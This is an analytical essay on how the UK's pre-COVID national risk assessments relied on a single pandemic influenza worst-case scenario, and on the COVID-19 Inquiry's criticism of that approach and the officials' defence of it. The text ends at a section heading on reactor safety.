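# Single worst-case scenarios in UK pandemic planning, the COVID-19 Inquiry, and AI risk registers

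## How the UK assessed national risks before COVID-19

Since 2005 the British government has kept a written assessment of the emergencies that could seriously harm the country, such as floods, power failures, terrorist attacks and disease outbreaks. Ministers, officials and local emergency planners use it to decide what to prepare for. From then until just before COVID-19, officials consistently described an influenza pandemic as the most significant civil emergency the country faced. As late as 2019, many people in the UK and abroad believed that few countries were better prepared for a pandemic. But in *Module 1 report*, Baroness Hallett (2024), chair of the statutory UK COVID-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone COVID-19.

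The UK kept a pandemic at the top of its list of national risks for some fifteen years and was still unprepared when one came. The risk assessments help explain why. They described an influenza pandemic and gave figures for how many people would fall ill and die. The only other entry for a new human disease described an outbreak with hundreds of deaths rather than hundreds of thousands.

### Three documents and their authors

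The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which the government set up in 2001 after fuel protests and widespread flooding, assessed national risks. It was part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates other departments. In 2005 the secretariat produced the first National Risk Assessment, a classified document about emergencies that could happen in the UK over the next five years. It revised the assessment every year from 2006 to 2014 and issued the last edition in 2016.

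The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) began in 2010 as a separate classified document. It covered broader dangers to national security, including events abroad, and looked twenty years ahead. Infectious disease generally belonged in the earlier assessment. In 2019 the secretariat merged the two under the NSRA name. According to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), the merger was meant to allow direct comparison of attacks with accidents and natural disasters, and of domestic risks with international ones. The merged assessment estimated likelihood over only two years.

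The third document, the National Risk Register, is the public version. The secretariat first published it in 2008, mainly for local planners, businesses and emergency responders. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely followed the UK method, and often the UK text.

Hargreaves (2023), who had run the secretariat from October 2020, explained to the Inquiry in *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* how an edition was produced. The Cabinet Office first asked departments to identify risks in their own fields. A department or agency then took ownership of each risk, wrote a scenario for it with the help of experts, and estimated its likelihood and the harm it would do. Finally, the secretariat plotted all the scenarios on a single grid. The Department of Health (the Department of Health and Social Care from 2018) owned both entries on new human diseases. A committee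 of modellers advised it on influenza, and the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised it on other new infections. The Cabinet Office recorded in the opening pages of the 2016 edition that the Prime Minister and a sub-committee of the National Security Council had agreed it.

The Inquiry has since released much of this classified material, mostly in 2023 and 2024, so entries that officials wrote in 2014, 2016 and 2019 often have later publication dates.

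### How a risk earned an entry

Officials assessed every risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario. In its method guidance for the 2016 edition, the Cabinet Office (2024) defined this as "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes it publicly as the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations, and explains that it is meant to help planners prepare proportionately. The scenario is neither a forecast nor the most likely course of events. Officials wanted a common standard because they could not usefully compare the best case for flooding with the worst case for terrorism.

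A scenario also had to be likely enough. In 2014 and 2016, a natural hazard or accident needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening at least once in the next five years. For deliberate attacks, officials looked instead for credible intelligence that somebody had the intent and the capability. In 2019 the threshold became 1 in 100,000, a smaller change than it looks because 1 in 20,000 over five years is about 1 in 100,000 a year. The Cabinet Office (2024), in its method for 2019, applied the new figure to "the next year" in one passage and to the next one to two years in another, so the annual threshold either stayed the same or fell by up to half. (The same document converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which should be 0.001%.) Either way the threshold was low, and the influenza scenario, at 1 to 2% a year, was at least 1,000 times as likely as required.

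The other test was whether a scenario could represent a group of risks. The assessments included only a selection of risks, meant to show planners what sorts of consequences to expect. In the 2016 guidance's example, a bomb in a shopping centre and a bomb in a crowded street would both leave dead and injured people and a great deal of rubble, so a single entry for a bomb in a crowded place covered both. When a department proposed a new risk, a cross-government steering group asked whether it had consequences that no existing entry captured, and whether it was much more likely than existing entries with similar consequences. Under the 2019 rules, a scenario could be left out and put on a list for later review just because it was similar to another, more likely risk.

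This selectiveness followed from the way the government used the results. It tried to build capabilities, such as the means to care for large numbers of casualties, that would serve in many different emergencies, and it did not write separate plans for most of them. To tell planners how large those capabilities should be, the secretariat drew up planning assumptions. For each type of consequence, it broadly took the figure from the scenario that would produce the most of it. The Cabinet Office's *2016 National Risk Assessment* (2016) calls this scenario the "driver" risk. In 2019 influenza was the driver for excess deaths, and the assumption was 820,000. The figures for the other scenarios under the same heading were far smaller: up to 3,000 deaths from cold and snow, up to 2,000 from a heatwave and up to 1,500 from poor air quality.

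### The grid of impact and likelihood

Officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood, then plotted it on a five-by-five grid. In *Pandemic Influenza* (2024), the full entry behind the 2016 influenza summary, the Department of Health scored deaths, casualties and economic damage at 5 each and psychological impact at 4. It put the economic damage at around £2,000 billion, most of it the value that economists assign to the lives lost. The overall impact score was 5, or "catastrophic".

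The department estimated likelihood by counting past pandemics. There had been four in a hundred years, and one of them, in 1918, had killed about the same share of the sick as the scenario assumed. One such event in a century is roughly a 1 in 20 chance over five years, which gave a likelihood score of 4 (a score of 3 meant a chance between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20). With an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, influenza was near the top right-hand corner of the grid and was rated "very high" overall.

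The scoring left room for judgement. Hargreaves quotes a passage from the 2009 assessment in which officials admitted that their method, applied strictly, gave influenza an impact of only 4, because a pandemic would not affect communications or the environment and would not disable any single essential service. They thought this clearly failed to reflect the scale of a pandemic, so they raised the score to 5 on expert advice, an exception they made for no other risk.

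The 2016 guidance expected the government to add specific contingency plans to its general capabilities for scenarios with the highest impact. Risks of limited to moderate impact could rely on the general capabilities alone. Emerging infectious diseases, the second disease entry, scored 3 for impact, which is "moderate". In 2019 officials coloured influenza red and emerging diseases amber. Influenza's likelihood score fell from 4 to 3 that year, but only because the assessors were looking two years ahead instead of five.

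### The two disease entries

Hallett gives the figures from the last three assessments before the pandemic. "Casualties" here means people who fall ill or are otherwise harmed but do not die.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
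| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza numbers come from a short multiplication. For 2019, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024) starts from a UK population of 65.6 million and assumes that half of them, 32.8 million, develop symptoms over as many as three waves of about fifteen weeks each. Of those, 2.5% die:

65.6 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 820,000

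The same method gave the load on hospitals. If 4% of the sick need a bed, that is 1,312,000 people, and if a quarter of these need the highest level of critical care, that is 328,000. The department had already used both main rates in 2014, in *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024). The 70,000 extra deaths in 2019 therefore come from a larger population figure, not a more dangerous virus. At a death rate of 2.5%, 30 million ill people means 750,000 deaths, and 32.8 million means 820,000.

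The fatality rate came from the 1918 pandemic, which killed 2 to 3% of those who fell ill and an estimated 200,000 to 250,000 people in the UK. In both 2014 and 2016, officials noted that a pandemic was unlikely to combine such a high rate of illness with such a high fatality rate, and they advised local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 extra deaths across the country instead. The 750,000 figure was for national planning. It was also for an unmitigated scenario, which estimates the harm as if nobody acted to reduce it. The department left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict.

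The full entries contained some alternatives to the headline figure. In 2019 the department described a pandemic with a fatality rate of 10%, which would kill 3.28 million people, and another in which antiviral drugs reduced the rate to 1% and deaths to 328,000. It also described a moderate pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, with 65,600 deaths, although the rates it lists for that case yield only about 42,600. All of these were influenza pandemics. The planning assumption for deaths used the central scenario.

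The scenario for emerging diseases was based on SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease that infected more than 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. In the 2014 entry, *Emerging infectious diseases* (2024), the Department of Health imagined infected travellers arriving in the UK and passing the virus to their families and close contacts, and then to hospital staff. It assumed 2,000 casualties and, with a fatality rate of up to 10%, 200 deaths. It also told planners to expect 100 contacts to follow up for every confirmed case. If all 2,000 casualties were confirmed cases, planners would have 200,000 contacts to trace.

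The ranges were wider in 2016 because the department put three kinds of infection under one heading. *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2023) lists a SARS-like respiratory disease with 200 deaths, a disease spread by insects or other carriers with 200 to 300, and a disease of the gut with 50. None of these figures is close to 1,000, so the range of 101 to 1,000 looks more like a band on the scoring scale than an estimate. The document describes sustained spread in the UK as unlikely. It also states that a respiratory infection could spread widely, as influenza does, and gives the Black Death as an extreme and less likely alternative. It rates confidence in the assessment as low.

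By 2019 the entry for emerging disease had returned to 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties. The department had in mind an airborne infection that spread quickly from person to person and made contact tracing difficult. Its examples were SARS and the 2015 outbreak in South Korea of MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), another coronavirus disease. Officials also listed different capabilities for emerging disease and influenza that year. For emerging disease, they listed staff for contact tracing, which was not on the influenza list, along with protective equipment, isolation units and places for quarantine. For influenza, they listed disease surveillance, stockpiles of countermeasures, plans for a surge of patients and for excess deaths, cover for absent workers, and public messages to encourage social distancing and hygiene.

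### The disease that came

COVID-19 was a coronavirus disease, like SARS and MERS, but it spread around the world as pandemic influenza does. The Government Office for Science's table *Influenza vs COVID planning assumptions 10 February 2020* (2020) compared the worst case for influenza with a provisional one for the new virus, including the fatality rate, how fast cases doubled and how long patients stayed infectious.

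People could pass on the coronavirus before they felt ill, or without ever feeling ill, so finding and isolating patients with symptoms was not enough to stop it. That approach had largely worked against SARS, because patients mostly infected others once they were visibly sick. There was also no coronavirus vaccine at the start, and no drug known to work. The influenza planners had expected to wait for a vaccine too, for at least four to six months after scientists isolated a new strain, but they had an advance agreement to buy it and a stockpile of antivirals to use in the meantime. The UK's first coronavirus vaccinations outside trials came in December 2020. Until then, the country had to limit infections mainly by keeping infected people away from everyone else, which required testing and tracing on a very large scale or, failing that, keeping nearly everyone at home.

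## The Inquiry's case against the single influenza scenario

In 2019, officials listed contact tracers for a small outbreak of a new disease but not for an influenza pandemic. Within months the country needed pandemic-scale contact tracing and did not have it. Hallett attributes this failure to the risk assessments.

Influenza was the only scenario of pandemic size, and officials assumed that it could represent every other kind of pandemic well enough. Hallett argues that planners who relied on the assessments therefore had no reason to prepare separately for another disease that might spread as widely. As a result, she says, they gave too little thought to the different skills, infrastructure, technology and resources it might require. She accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. She also thinks it was rational to have one entry for influenza and another for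 a small outbreak like SARS, but she objects that officials assessed nothing else.

Her argument is about whether a set of scenarios covers an event, meaning that preparing for the set would supply every capability the event calls for, at the scale needed. Matt Hancock, Health Secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) a rough account of what the existing preparations supplied. The stockpile of protective equipment was meant for influenza but suited other respiratory diseases too, although staff struggled to distribute it fast enough. The antivirals worked only against influenza. British scientists developed a coronavirus test within days of the publication of the virus's genetic code, but the government had no workable plan for producing and running tests in large numbers. There was no large-scale contact tracing. Hancock thought the failure to plan for stopping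 a pandemic was a much bigger error than choosing the wrong disease.

COVID-19 required the methods planned for the small scenario, but on the scale of the large one. According to Hallett, testing, tracing and isolation were already routine for "high consequence" infectious diseases, the official term for dangerous infections that need a specialist response. She thinks that if officials had considered these diseases and pandemics together, they would have had a system they could scale up. They kept the two apart, and Hallett received no adequate explanation of why this gap existed. The only UK-wide pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza, though it stated that planners could adapt it to an outbreak such as SARS. Officials summed up this assumption as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that it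 had not worked out well in practice.

### How the second entry became so small

The figures for emerging diseases in 2014 and 2016 are based on advice that the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens gave the health department in February 2013. The committee called an event like the SARS outbreak "likely" and "probable", but added that it could not yet estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The department used the estimate to write a scenario with 200 deaths but left out the warning, and planners had no entry for the larger outbreaks that the committee could not quantify.

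Hallett calls it a significant error to make SARS the sole basis for the scenario. "Sole" slightly overstates the point, since the 2016 entry also described gut and insect-borne infections, and the 2019 entry mentioned MERS. But all three editions gave a figure of 200 deaths for a respiratory disease, even after the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea.

The scenario with 2,000 casualties was modelled on SARS, which health authorities had contained, so it had successful containment built into it. The 2019 entry assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control, whereas the influenza entry assumed no countermeasures at all. Their death tolls, 200 and 820,000, were therefore not a like-for-like comparison of the two diseases. Officials may well have believed they were being pessimistic, because Hallett's table of past epidemics shows only four SARS cases in the UK and no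 deaths, and 2,000 casualties is 500 times that number of cases.

The method also made it awkward to record what the committee did not know. Every entry needed scores for likelihood and impact, and the committee had offered no estimate of either for anything larger than SARS. They could still have entered a rough figure and marked it as uncertain. In 2016 they rated their confidence in the emerging disease entry as low, so they had a way to record uncertainty.

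### The missing SARS and MERS plans

Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had developed a national contingency plan for SARS that drew on the lessons of the 2002 to 2003 outbreak and would be the basis for dealing with any future one. Hallett asked the government for this plan but received no UK-wide plan for SARS, MERS or any other high consequence infectious disease. She wrote that she was not satisfied that such plans had ever existed.

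She did receive two interim documents from public health agencies. In December 2003, the Health Protection Agency wrote a plan for its own response to SARS, for use alongside the SARS plans of the UK's health departments and the NHS. Its successor, Public Health England, wrote one for MERS in 2014 and marked it as internal. She found no separate document that set out a UK-wide strategy, the likely effects on health services and wider society, or measures such as compulsory quarantine, contact tracing and border controls.

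Despite this finding, a national plan may once have existed. The 2003 document mentions companion plans, which may have been written and since disappeared. But the Inquiry could legally compel disclosure, and a plan that the government could not produce even then was unlikely to have been much use in January 2020.

The missing plans also complicate Hallett's argument that planners did not prepare for a non-influenza pandemic because the assessments contained no such scenario. Every edition included a SARS scenario, yet the government could not show that it had a national plan for SARS. Including a disease in the assessments was evidently not enough to make planners prepare for it, so adding a third disease might not have led to a plan either. Hallett partly allows for this when she criticises the weak connection between the assessments and the plans, which she counts as a separate flaw.

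### The black swan dispute

Hallett's case would fail if nobody could have foreseen a pandemic like COVID-19. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the term "black swan" in 2007 for a catastrophic event outside all experience and reasonable expectation. According to Hallett, a number of witnesses and government departments tried to class COVID-19 as a black swan.

Hallett cites two opening statements to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) as examples of the black swan defence, the claim that nobody could have expected the pandemic, but neither lawyer used the phrase or went that far. Counsel for the Department of Health and Social Care called "unprecedented" the most accurate description of what had happened, and asked Hallett not to judge earlier decisions through a "retroscope". Counsel for the Government Office for Science said that the pandemic was unprecedented in its duration, noting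 that the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies had met 105 times in two years, when its previous record was 22 meetings over seven months. Hancock came closer to the defence when he told the Inquiry that "nobody was to know", while explaining why he had not ordered more work on testing and stockpiles in his first 18 months as Health Secretary. He also agreed that a plan for a generic respiratory disease would have been better.

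Against the stronger claim, Hallett points to four large outbreaks of dangerous new infections between 2002 and the pandemic. She counts MERS in Saudi Arabia and MERS in South Korea as separate outbreaks, so coronaviruses caused three of the four. She also cites scientists' warnings about respiratory viruses, including a September 2019 report on pandemic preparedness from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on disease surveillance, told the Inquiry that before 2020 a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet". Hallett concludes that such a pandemic was foreseeable, and that the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat made a fundamental error by leaving it out of the assessments.

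In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 15 June 2023* (2023), David Alexander, a professor of disaster risk at University College London, objects to the government's description of another new pandemic as "a realistic possibility". He suggests "inevitability" instead, because pandemics have recurred throughout recorded history. That history is a good reason to expect some pandemic, which the UK already did, but it does not show that officials should have expected a disease other than influenza.

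Hallett agreed with Whitworth and his fellow expert Charlotte Hammer that it was unreasonable to expect the UK to be fully prepared for a hypothetical epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. But she found that officials could and should have assessed the risk.

### What officials could have known before 2020

Much of the testimony for this finding dates from 2023, so Whitworth's "reasonable bet" and Alexander's "inevitability" are both judgements made with hindsight. A fairer test uses only what people wrote before the pandemic.

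Some of that evidence is strong and comes from the government's own files. The advisory committee gave its warning in 2013. In 2016 the health department wrote in its emerging disease entry that a respiratory infection could spread widely, as influenza does. The department's internal risk register for late 2019, which counsel showed Hancock at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, listed the risk that the department would respond inadequately to a major outbreak "such as pandemic flu or other novel infection". The boxes for measures to reduce that risk were empty. Hancock could not explain why, though he insisted that work was under way. Officials had already described a large outbreak of something other than influenza, so they did not need hindsight to think of one.

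The likelihood threshold would not have excluded a non-influenza pandemic either. If officials had guessed that one on this scale would come only once in a thousand years, its chance over five years would have been about 1 in 200, a hundred times the minimum for the 2016 assessment. The rule that one scenario could represent others with similar consequences was a more serious obstacle. A coronavirus pandemic would fill hospitals and mortuaries much as an influenza pandemic would, so it could easily look like a duplicate. The two differed more in what the country would need to respond than in their consequences.

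Other evidence from before 2020 gives Hallett's case less support. She reports that experts throughout the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat. Dame Sally Davies, England's Chief Medical Officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other pandemics in the 2011 strategy. Two successive Government Chief Scientific Advisers did criticise the assessments in writing. Sir Mark Walport complained in 2013 that they neglected prevention, and Sir Patrick Vallance complained in 2019 that they neglected links between risks. But Hallett quotes no letter in which either man asked for a second pandemic scenario, and she names nobody inside government who pressed officials to fill that gap, although anyone who looked for it could have seen it.

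Hindsight also affects judgments about what the missing scenario should have contained. Hancock pointed out to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that influenza plans assume people without symptoms can infect others. A plan based on the dangerous coronaviruses known at the time would have assumed they could not. Transmission without symptoms mattered a great deal in early 2020, and the influenza plan was closer to the truth about it than a SARS plan with larger numbers would have been.

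This counts against a scenario for a coronavirus in particular. Hallett writes that a pandemic coronavirus was foreseeable, and three sentences later that officials should have assessed "a novel pathogen with the potential to reach pandemic scale". Her second version is easier to defend, because planners would have varied the traits that determine the response, such as how a disease spreads, how many people it kills and whether people pass it on before they feel ill, without guessing the family of virus. Hancock favoured much the same approach for the future, under the name "Disease X", which health agencies use for an unknown pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

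### The Royal Academy of Engineering's review

The government had already received similar advice from engineers. In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA. It was the first external review of the assessment. The academy delivered its report that September and published a version for a wider audience in 2023.

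That version, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, describes a review of methods across all kinds of risk. The reviewers looked at how officials designed scenarios, how they handled risks that occur together or trigger each other, how far ahead they looked, and how they used data and outside expertise. They interviewed people responsible for managing risks and compiled 17 case studies, mostly of practice outside the national assessment. One covers National Grid's electricity system operator, which had four scenarios for British energy up to 2050 that differed in how fast the country cut its carbon emissions and how much society changed. Planners could use them to look for investments they were unlikely to regret whichever scenario occurred.

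In 2021 the academy recommended that the government generate a range of scenarios for each risk, to explore uncertainty and find out what further planning it needed. In the published version this became one of seven principles of good practice, on the grounds that several scenarios can reveal a need for different capabilities. Another principle was to give less weight to likelihood. The academy also had the benefit of hindsight, and the foreword refers to the experience of the pandemic. But its case for several scenarios draws on long-standing practice in other fields and would apply equally to floods or power failures.

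Taken literally, though, a range of scenarios for each risk would not have solved the problem, because the 2019 influenza entry already described milder and deadlier variants, all of them influenza. If officials treat "influenza pandemic" as the risk, they can write ten scenarios for it and never consider a disease for which they have no antivirals. They also need to ask whether they have defined the risk too narrowly.

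Four scientists supported using a range of scenarios in their evidence to Hallett. They were Walport, Vallance, Sir Christopher Whitty, who became England's Chief Medical Officer in October 2019, and John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. They wanted planners to consider every route by which a disease might spread. This did not mean a separate plan for each one. Vallance said that ready-made responses to every eventuality were impossible and that generic capabilities were what mattered, and Whitty spoke of "building blocks". Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, objected that it lacked the capacity to produce several pandemic scenarios.

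### The five flaws and Recommendation 3

Hallett found five flaws in the assessments, the first of which was reliance on a single scenario. She responds to all five in her third recommendation, addressed jointly to the UK government and the devolved administrations.

| Flaw | What Recommendation 3 asks for |
|---|---|
| Officials relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and on its likelihood. | A wider range of scenarios that represents the different risks and the range of each kind of risk |
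| Planners concentrated on coping with the disease and neglected ways to stop it spreading. | Consideration of how to prevent and mitigate an emergency, as well as how to deal with its consequences |
| Officials took too little account of how one emergency, or the response to it, can lead to others. | A full analysis of how the combined impacts of different risks may complicate or worsen an emergency |
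| Officials failed to appreciate long-term risks, such as poor health, and their effect on vulnerable people. | An assessment of long-term as well as short-term risks and how they may interact, and of each risk's impact on vulnerable people |
| Officials did not connect the assessment closely enough to strategy and plans, and so neglected needs such as testing, tracing and isolation. | An approach that takes account of the UK's capacity and capabilities |

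Under the recommendation, assessments should also reflect the particular circumstances of England, Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the UK as a whole. Hallett noted that the government had adopted some of the academy's advice in 2022, but she considered the work unfinished.

In the full text, Hallett asks for an approach that "moves away from a reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios". Earlier in the same chapter she favours several scenarios "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case", so the worst case would remain as one of them. The executive summary omits the word "single", so somebody who read only the summary might think that she wanted to abolish worst cases. Her phrase about the different risks and the range of each kind goes further than the academy's "each risk", because officials could not satisfy it with variants of influenza alone.

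She does not say how many scenarios planners should use, but her criticism of the 2011 strategy suggests what she had in mind. Planners would start with a range of possible pathogen characteristics, work out how severe the effects of each would be, and then set out possible interventions with their likely benefits and side effects. She suggests preparing policy responses for fatality rates from 0.01% to 10% and beyond.

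## The case for planning from one worst case

The two officials best placed to defend the old method did so in written statements before they gave evidence in person. Hammond (2023), in *Witness Statement of Katharine Hammond*, spoke for the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which she had led. Wormald (2023), in *Sixth Witness Statement of Sir Christopher Stephen Wormald*, spoke for the health department, where he had been the most senior civil servant since 2016. Planners used the influenza scenario to work out what the country would need in a very bad emergency, and both officials expected most of that to be useful whatever the cause. They therefore thought the scenario did not need to predict COVID-19, and neither claimed that it had.

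### Planning for common consequences

The secretariat worked from the idea, which it called Integrated Emergency Management, that many kinds of incident need much the same capabilities. The police and fire service, for example, attend floods, explosions and train crashes. Local bodies hold most of these capabilities, and national bodies provide specialist services that no single area could sensibly maintain, such as the Government Decontamination Service.

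Hammond says the secretariat sent local and national responders the planning assumptions it drew from the scenarios. It also used the assumptions in a programme that tracked 22 capabilities, each overseen by a department, and checked how those capabilities would perform against a representative sample of risks.

Hargreaves argues that preparing for common consequences leaves the UK more flexible than preparing for every scenario. He points out that the 2019 assumptions based on influenza included disruption to the NHS and schools, effects on mental health, and public outrage, all of which a coronavirus pandemic would also cause. The Cabinet Office still describes its scenarios as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning.

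This reflects Hammond's view that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to anticipate and plan for everything. Since responders always have to adapt their plans to each emergency, she would use risk assessment to identify what kinds of capability might be needed and how much of each, then rely on systems that can rearrange those capabilities quickly. Counsel for the Treasury made a similar point about the economy in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 July 2023* (2023). He said detailed plans for every possible shock would need continual updating and might not fit the shock that came.

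Wormald applies the argument to disease. Pathogens vary so widely in how easily they spread and how many people they kill that his department could not prepare for each combination. It aimed for core capabilities that would work against both known and new diseases. He thinks the route of transmission matters a great deal. Reducing sexual contact, for instance, would do little against an infection that people catch by swallowing traces of faeces. But respiratory diseases share a route, so keeping people apart should help against most of them. The department therefore expected its influenza assumptions to be at least relevant to other respiratory diseases.

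Wormald also doubts that a plan for SARS or MERS would have served the country better. Both diseases killed a larger share of patients than COVID-19 but caused outbreaks small enough to contain, so a plan modelled on them would have relied on specialist units treating small numbers of people. COVID-19 required a response from the whole of society, as planners had expected an influenza pandemic would. He concludes that a virus's family is a poor guide to the emergency it will cause. This argument is much weaker against Hallett's broader version of the missing scenario, which did not specify a virus family.

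### Expert opinion, capacity and comparison

Officials could also say that they had followed scientific advice. Experts across the West ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hargreaves adds that they told the government coronaviruses were less likely to cause a pandemic, because of their death rates and how they spread. Wormald notes that many comparable European countries took a similar approach. A civil servant in 2019 would have needed a good reason to plan differently.

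Even if influenza is the greatest threat, preparing for it can still leave out something that another pandemic would require. David Cameron, Prime Minister from 2010 to 2016, gave an example in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 June 2023* (2023). He had checked whether the planning documents considered a pandemic spread widely by people without symptoms, and said that nobody had asked about one. If they had, he thought, requests for more protective equipment would have followed, and his government would have paid for it. He warned against groupthink, but would not say that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because an influenza pandemic could still come.

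The argument from capacity is easier to check. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of the response to severe pandemic influenza. It exposed weaknesses, and ministers ordered a programme of work to correct them. A board of officials met 12 times between March 2017 and November 2018 to oversee the work. Then the government told the secretariat to concentrate on Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the secretariat told ministers that most of its programmes would stop, though it would protect the work on emergency legislation and excess deaths. Officials never finished several parts of the influenza programme, including a new version of the 2011 strategy.

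Hammond argues convincingly that an organisation that could not finish preparing for one pandemic would have struggled to prepare for four. Yet Operation Yellowhammer also trained around 15,000 civil servants in crisis management, so the government could find people when the Prime Minister made something a priority. The secretariat's capacity was limited, but ministers had some control over that limit. The limit also applied mainly to building capabilities. Writing scenarios takes far fewer resources, and the 2019 influenza entry already contained several variants. A second scenario adds to the capabilities needed only where it calls for something that preparing for the first does not already provide.

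Using one scenario for each risk also let ministers compare risks on a single grid. If the health department had entered ten pandemics and the environment department one flood, it would have been hard to tell which risk was greater. This mattered to Hammond because, when she arrived in 2016, ministers at the centre of government paid more attention to attacks than to accidents and natural hazards. The ministerial committee that dealt with hazards had not met for more than three years. Senior officials asked her to put attacks and hazards on the same grid, and she supported the idea, partly because it would force people who worried about terrorism to look at pandemics too.

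The 2019 assessment did this, using scales broad enough to compare casualties with damage to international relations. But although the grid needs only one scenario for each risk, planners can use others to work out what to build. The comparison also wasn't always like for like, as the two disease entries showed.

### When one scenario can stand for another

The defence holds only if the influenza scenario is at least as severe as the pandemics it was meant to represent, and preparing for it builds all the capabilities they would require. If a pandemic requires ten capabilities and preparing for influenza provides only nine, the country still lacks the tenth, however severe the influenza scenario is.

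Suppose A(k) is the amount of capability k that scenario A calls for, and B(k) is the amount that event B calls for. Then A covers B only if

A(k) ≥ B(k) for every capability k

With several scenarios, planners can take the largest amount that any of them calls for under each capability and compare that with B.

The secretariat did something close to this when it took the largest figure for each planning assumption, but those figures were mostly for consequences, such as deaths, casualties and disruption. Health workers trace contacts to reduce those consequences, so planners could not use the assessment's figures for deaths and hospital admissions to work out how many tracers they needed.

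Wormald replies that planning for influenza did not lead the department to underestimate the harm, because its scenario involved more hospital patients and more deaths than COVID-19 caused. He is right about the numbers. Counsel for bereaved families in Scotland put UK deaths at over 227,000 when she questioned Cameron, far below the 820,000 in the 2019 scenario. But comparing the two disease entries from 2019 shows that a higher death toll does not make one scenario enough for planning.

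The influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths and 32.8 million casualties, compared with 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties in the scenario for emerging disease. Planners still had a reason to keep the smaller scenario. As Hallett points out, it was the only one of the two that assumed contact tracing, and it did so for an outbreak of about 2,000 cases.

The table below applies the test to seven capabilities. Entries come from the 2019 assessment unless the table gives another source, and J marks a judgement rather than an official figure or statement. "Yes" in the last column means the scenarios required enough of the capability, whether or not anybody had built it.

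| Capability | Influenza scenario | Emerging disease scenario | Larger demand | Enough for a pandemic like COVID-19? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 1,312,000 patients | At most 2,000 patients (J) | 1,312,000 patients | Yes (J) |
| Managing deaths | 820,000 | 200 | 820,000 | Yes (J) |
| Cover for absent workers | Up to 20% absent in the peak weeks | Very little (J) | Up to 20% absent | Roughly (J) |
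| Protective equipment | Stockpile, according to Hancock | Listed, for a small outbreak | The influenza stockpile (J) | Partly (J) |
| Drugs | Stockpiled antivirals | Possibly none that work (2014 edition) | Antivirals for influenza | No (J) |
| Isolation and quarantine | Not listed | Listed, for a small outbreak | Enough for about 2,000 cases (J) | No (J) |
| Contact tracing | Not listed | About 2,000 cases | About 2,000 cases | No (J) |

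The defence works for the first three rows, where influenza dominates. Hammond reports that absence in most sectors stayed below 25% during the pandemic, at least close to what planners had been told to expect. The answer is less clear for protective equipment, because Wormald accepts that a virus that spreads without symptoms creates extra demand outside hospitals and clinics. He also accepts that the NHS could not have expanded its specialist isolation units to cope with a pandemic, because each patient takes up so many resources.

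The bottom row matters most for Hallett's argument. Combining the two scenarios still gives a tracing system with capacity for about 2,000 cases, and an epidemic with 200 new cases a day would use up that capacity in ten days.

Multiplying everything by 16,400 would not have given planners a workable plan for contact tracing. Officials had assumed 100 contacts for each confirmed case of a disease like SARS. At that rate, 32.8 million cases would produce 3.28 billion contacts, fifty times the population of the UK. No country could trace that many contacts in an unchecked pandemic. Large-scale tracing is useful mainly while infections are still fairly low, or after other measures have brought them down. The missing scenario therefore needed to include how quickly cases would rise and at what point tracers would be overwhelmed, as well as how many people would fall ill.

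Hammond concedes that the secretariat would clearly have been better prepared if its scenario had been closer to COVID-19, and that planning for several scenarios "may well have helped". A scenario with no available treatment might have led planners to work on developing drugs quickly. One with faster transmission, or transmission without symptoms, might have led them to consider lockdowns and the economic damage these would do. When ministers met to discuss pandemic influenza in February 2017, somebody had already suggested considering whether to ask people outside essential services to stay at home. Hammond's list of what a different scenario might have prompted does not include contact tracing.

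The test also assumes that a country prepares for the scenarios it has, which the UK had not fully done. In their brief for the Prime Minister before the same meeting, officials described England as reasonably well prepared for a mild to moderate strain of influenza, but warned that a severe one would require "more extreme and novel measures". Hammond confirmed in her oral evidence that no inspectorate checked whether departments were ready for the risks they were responsible for (transcript, UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *16 June 2023*, 2023). If the UK had prepared for the severe influenza in its own assessment, it would have had more hospital and mortuary capacity in 2020, but still no large tracing system.

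### A precedent from reactor safety

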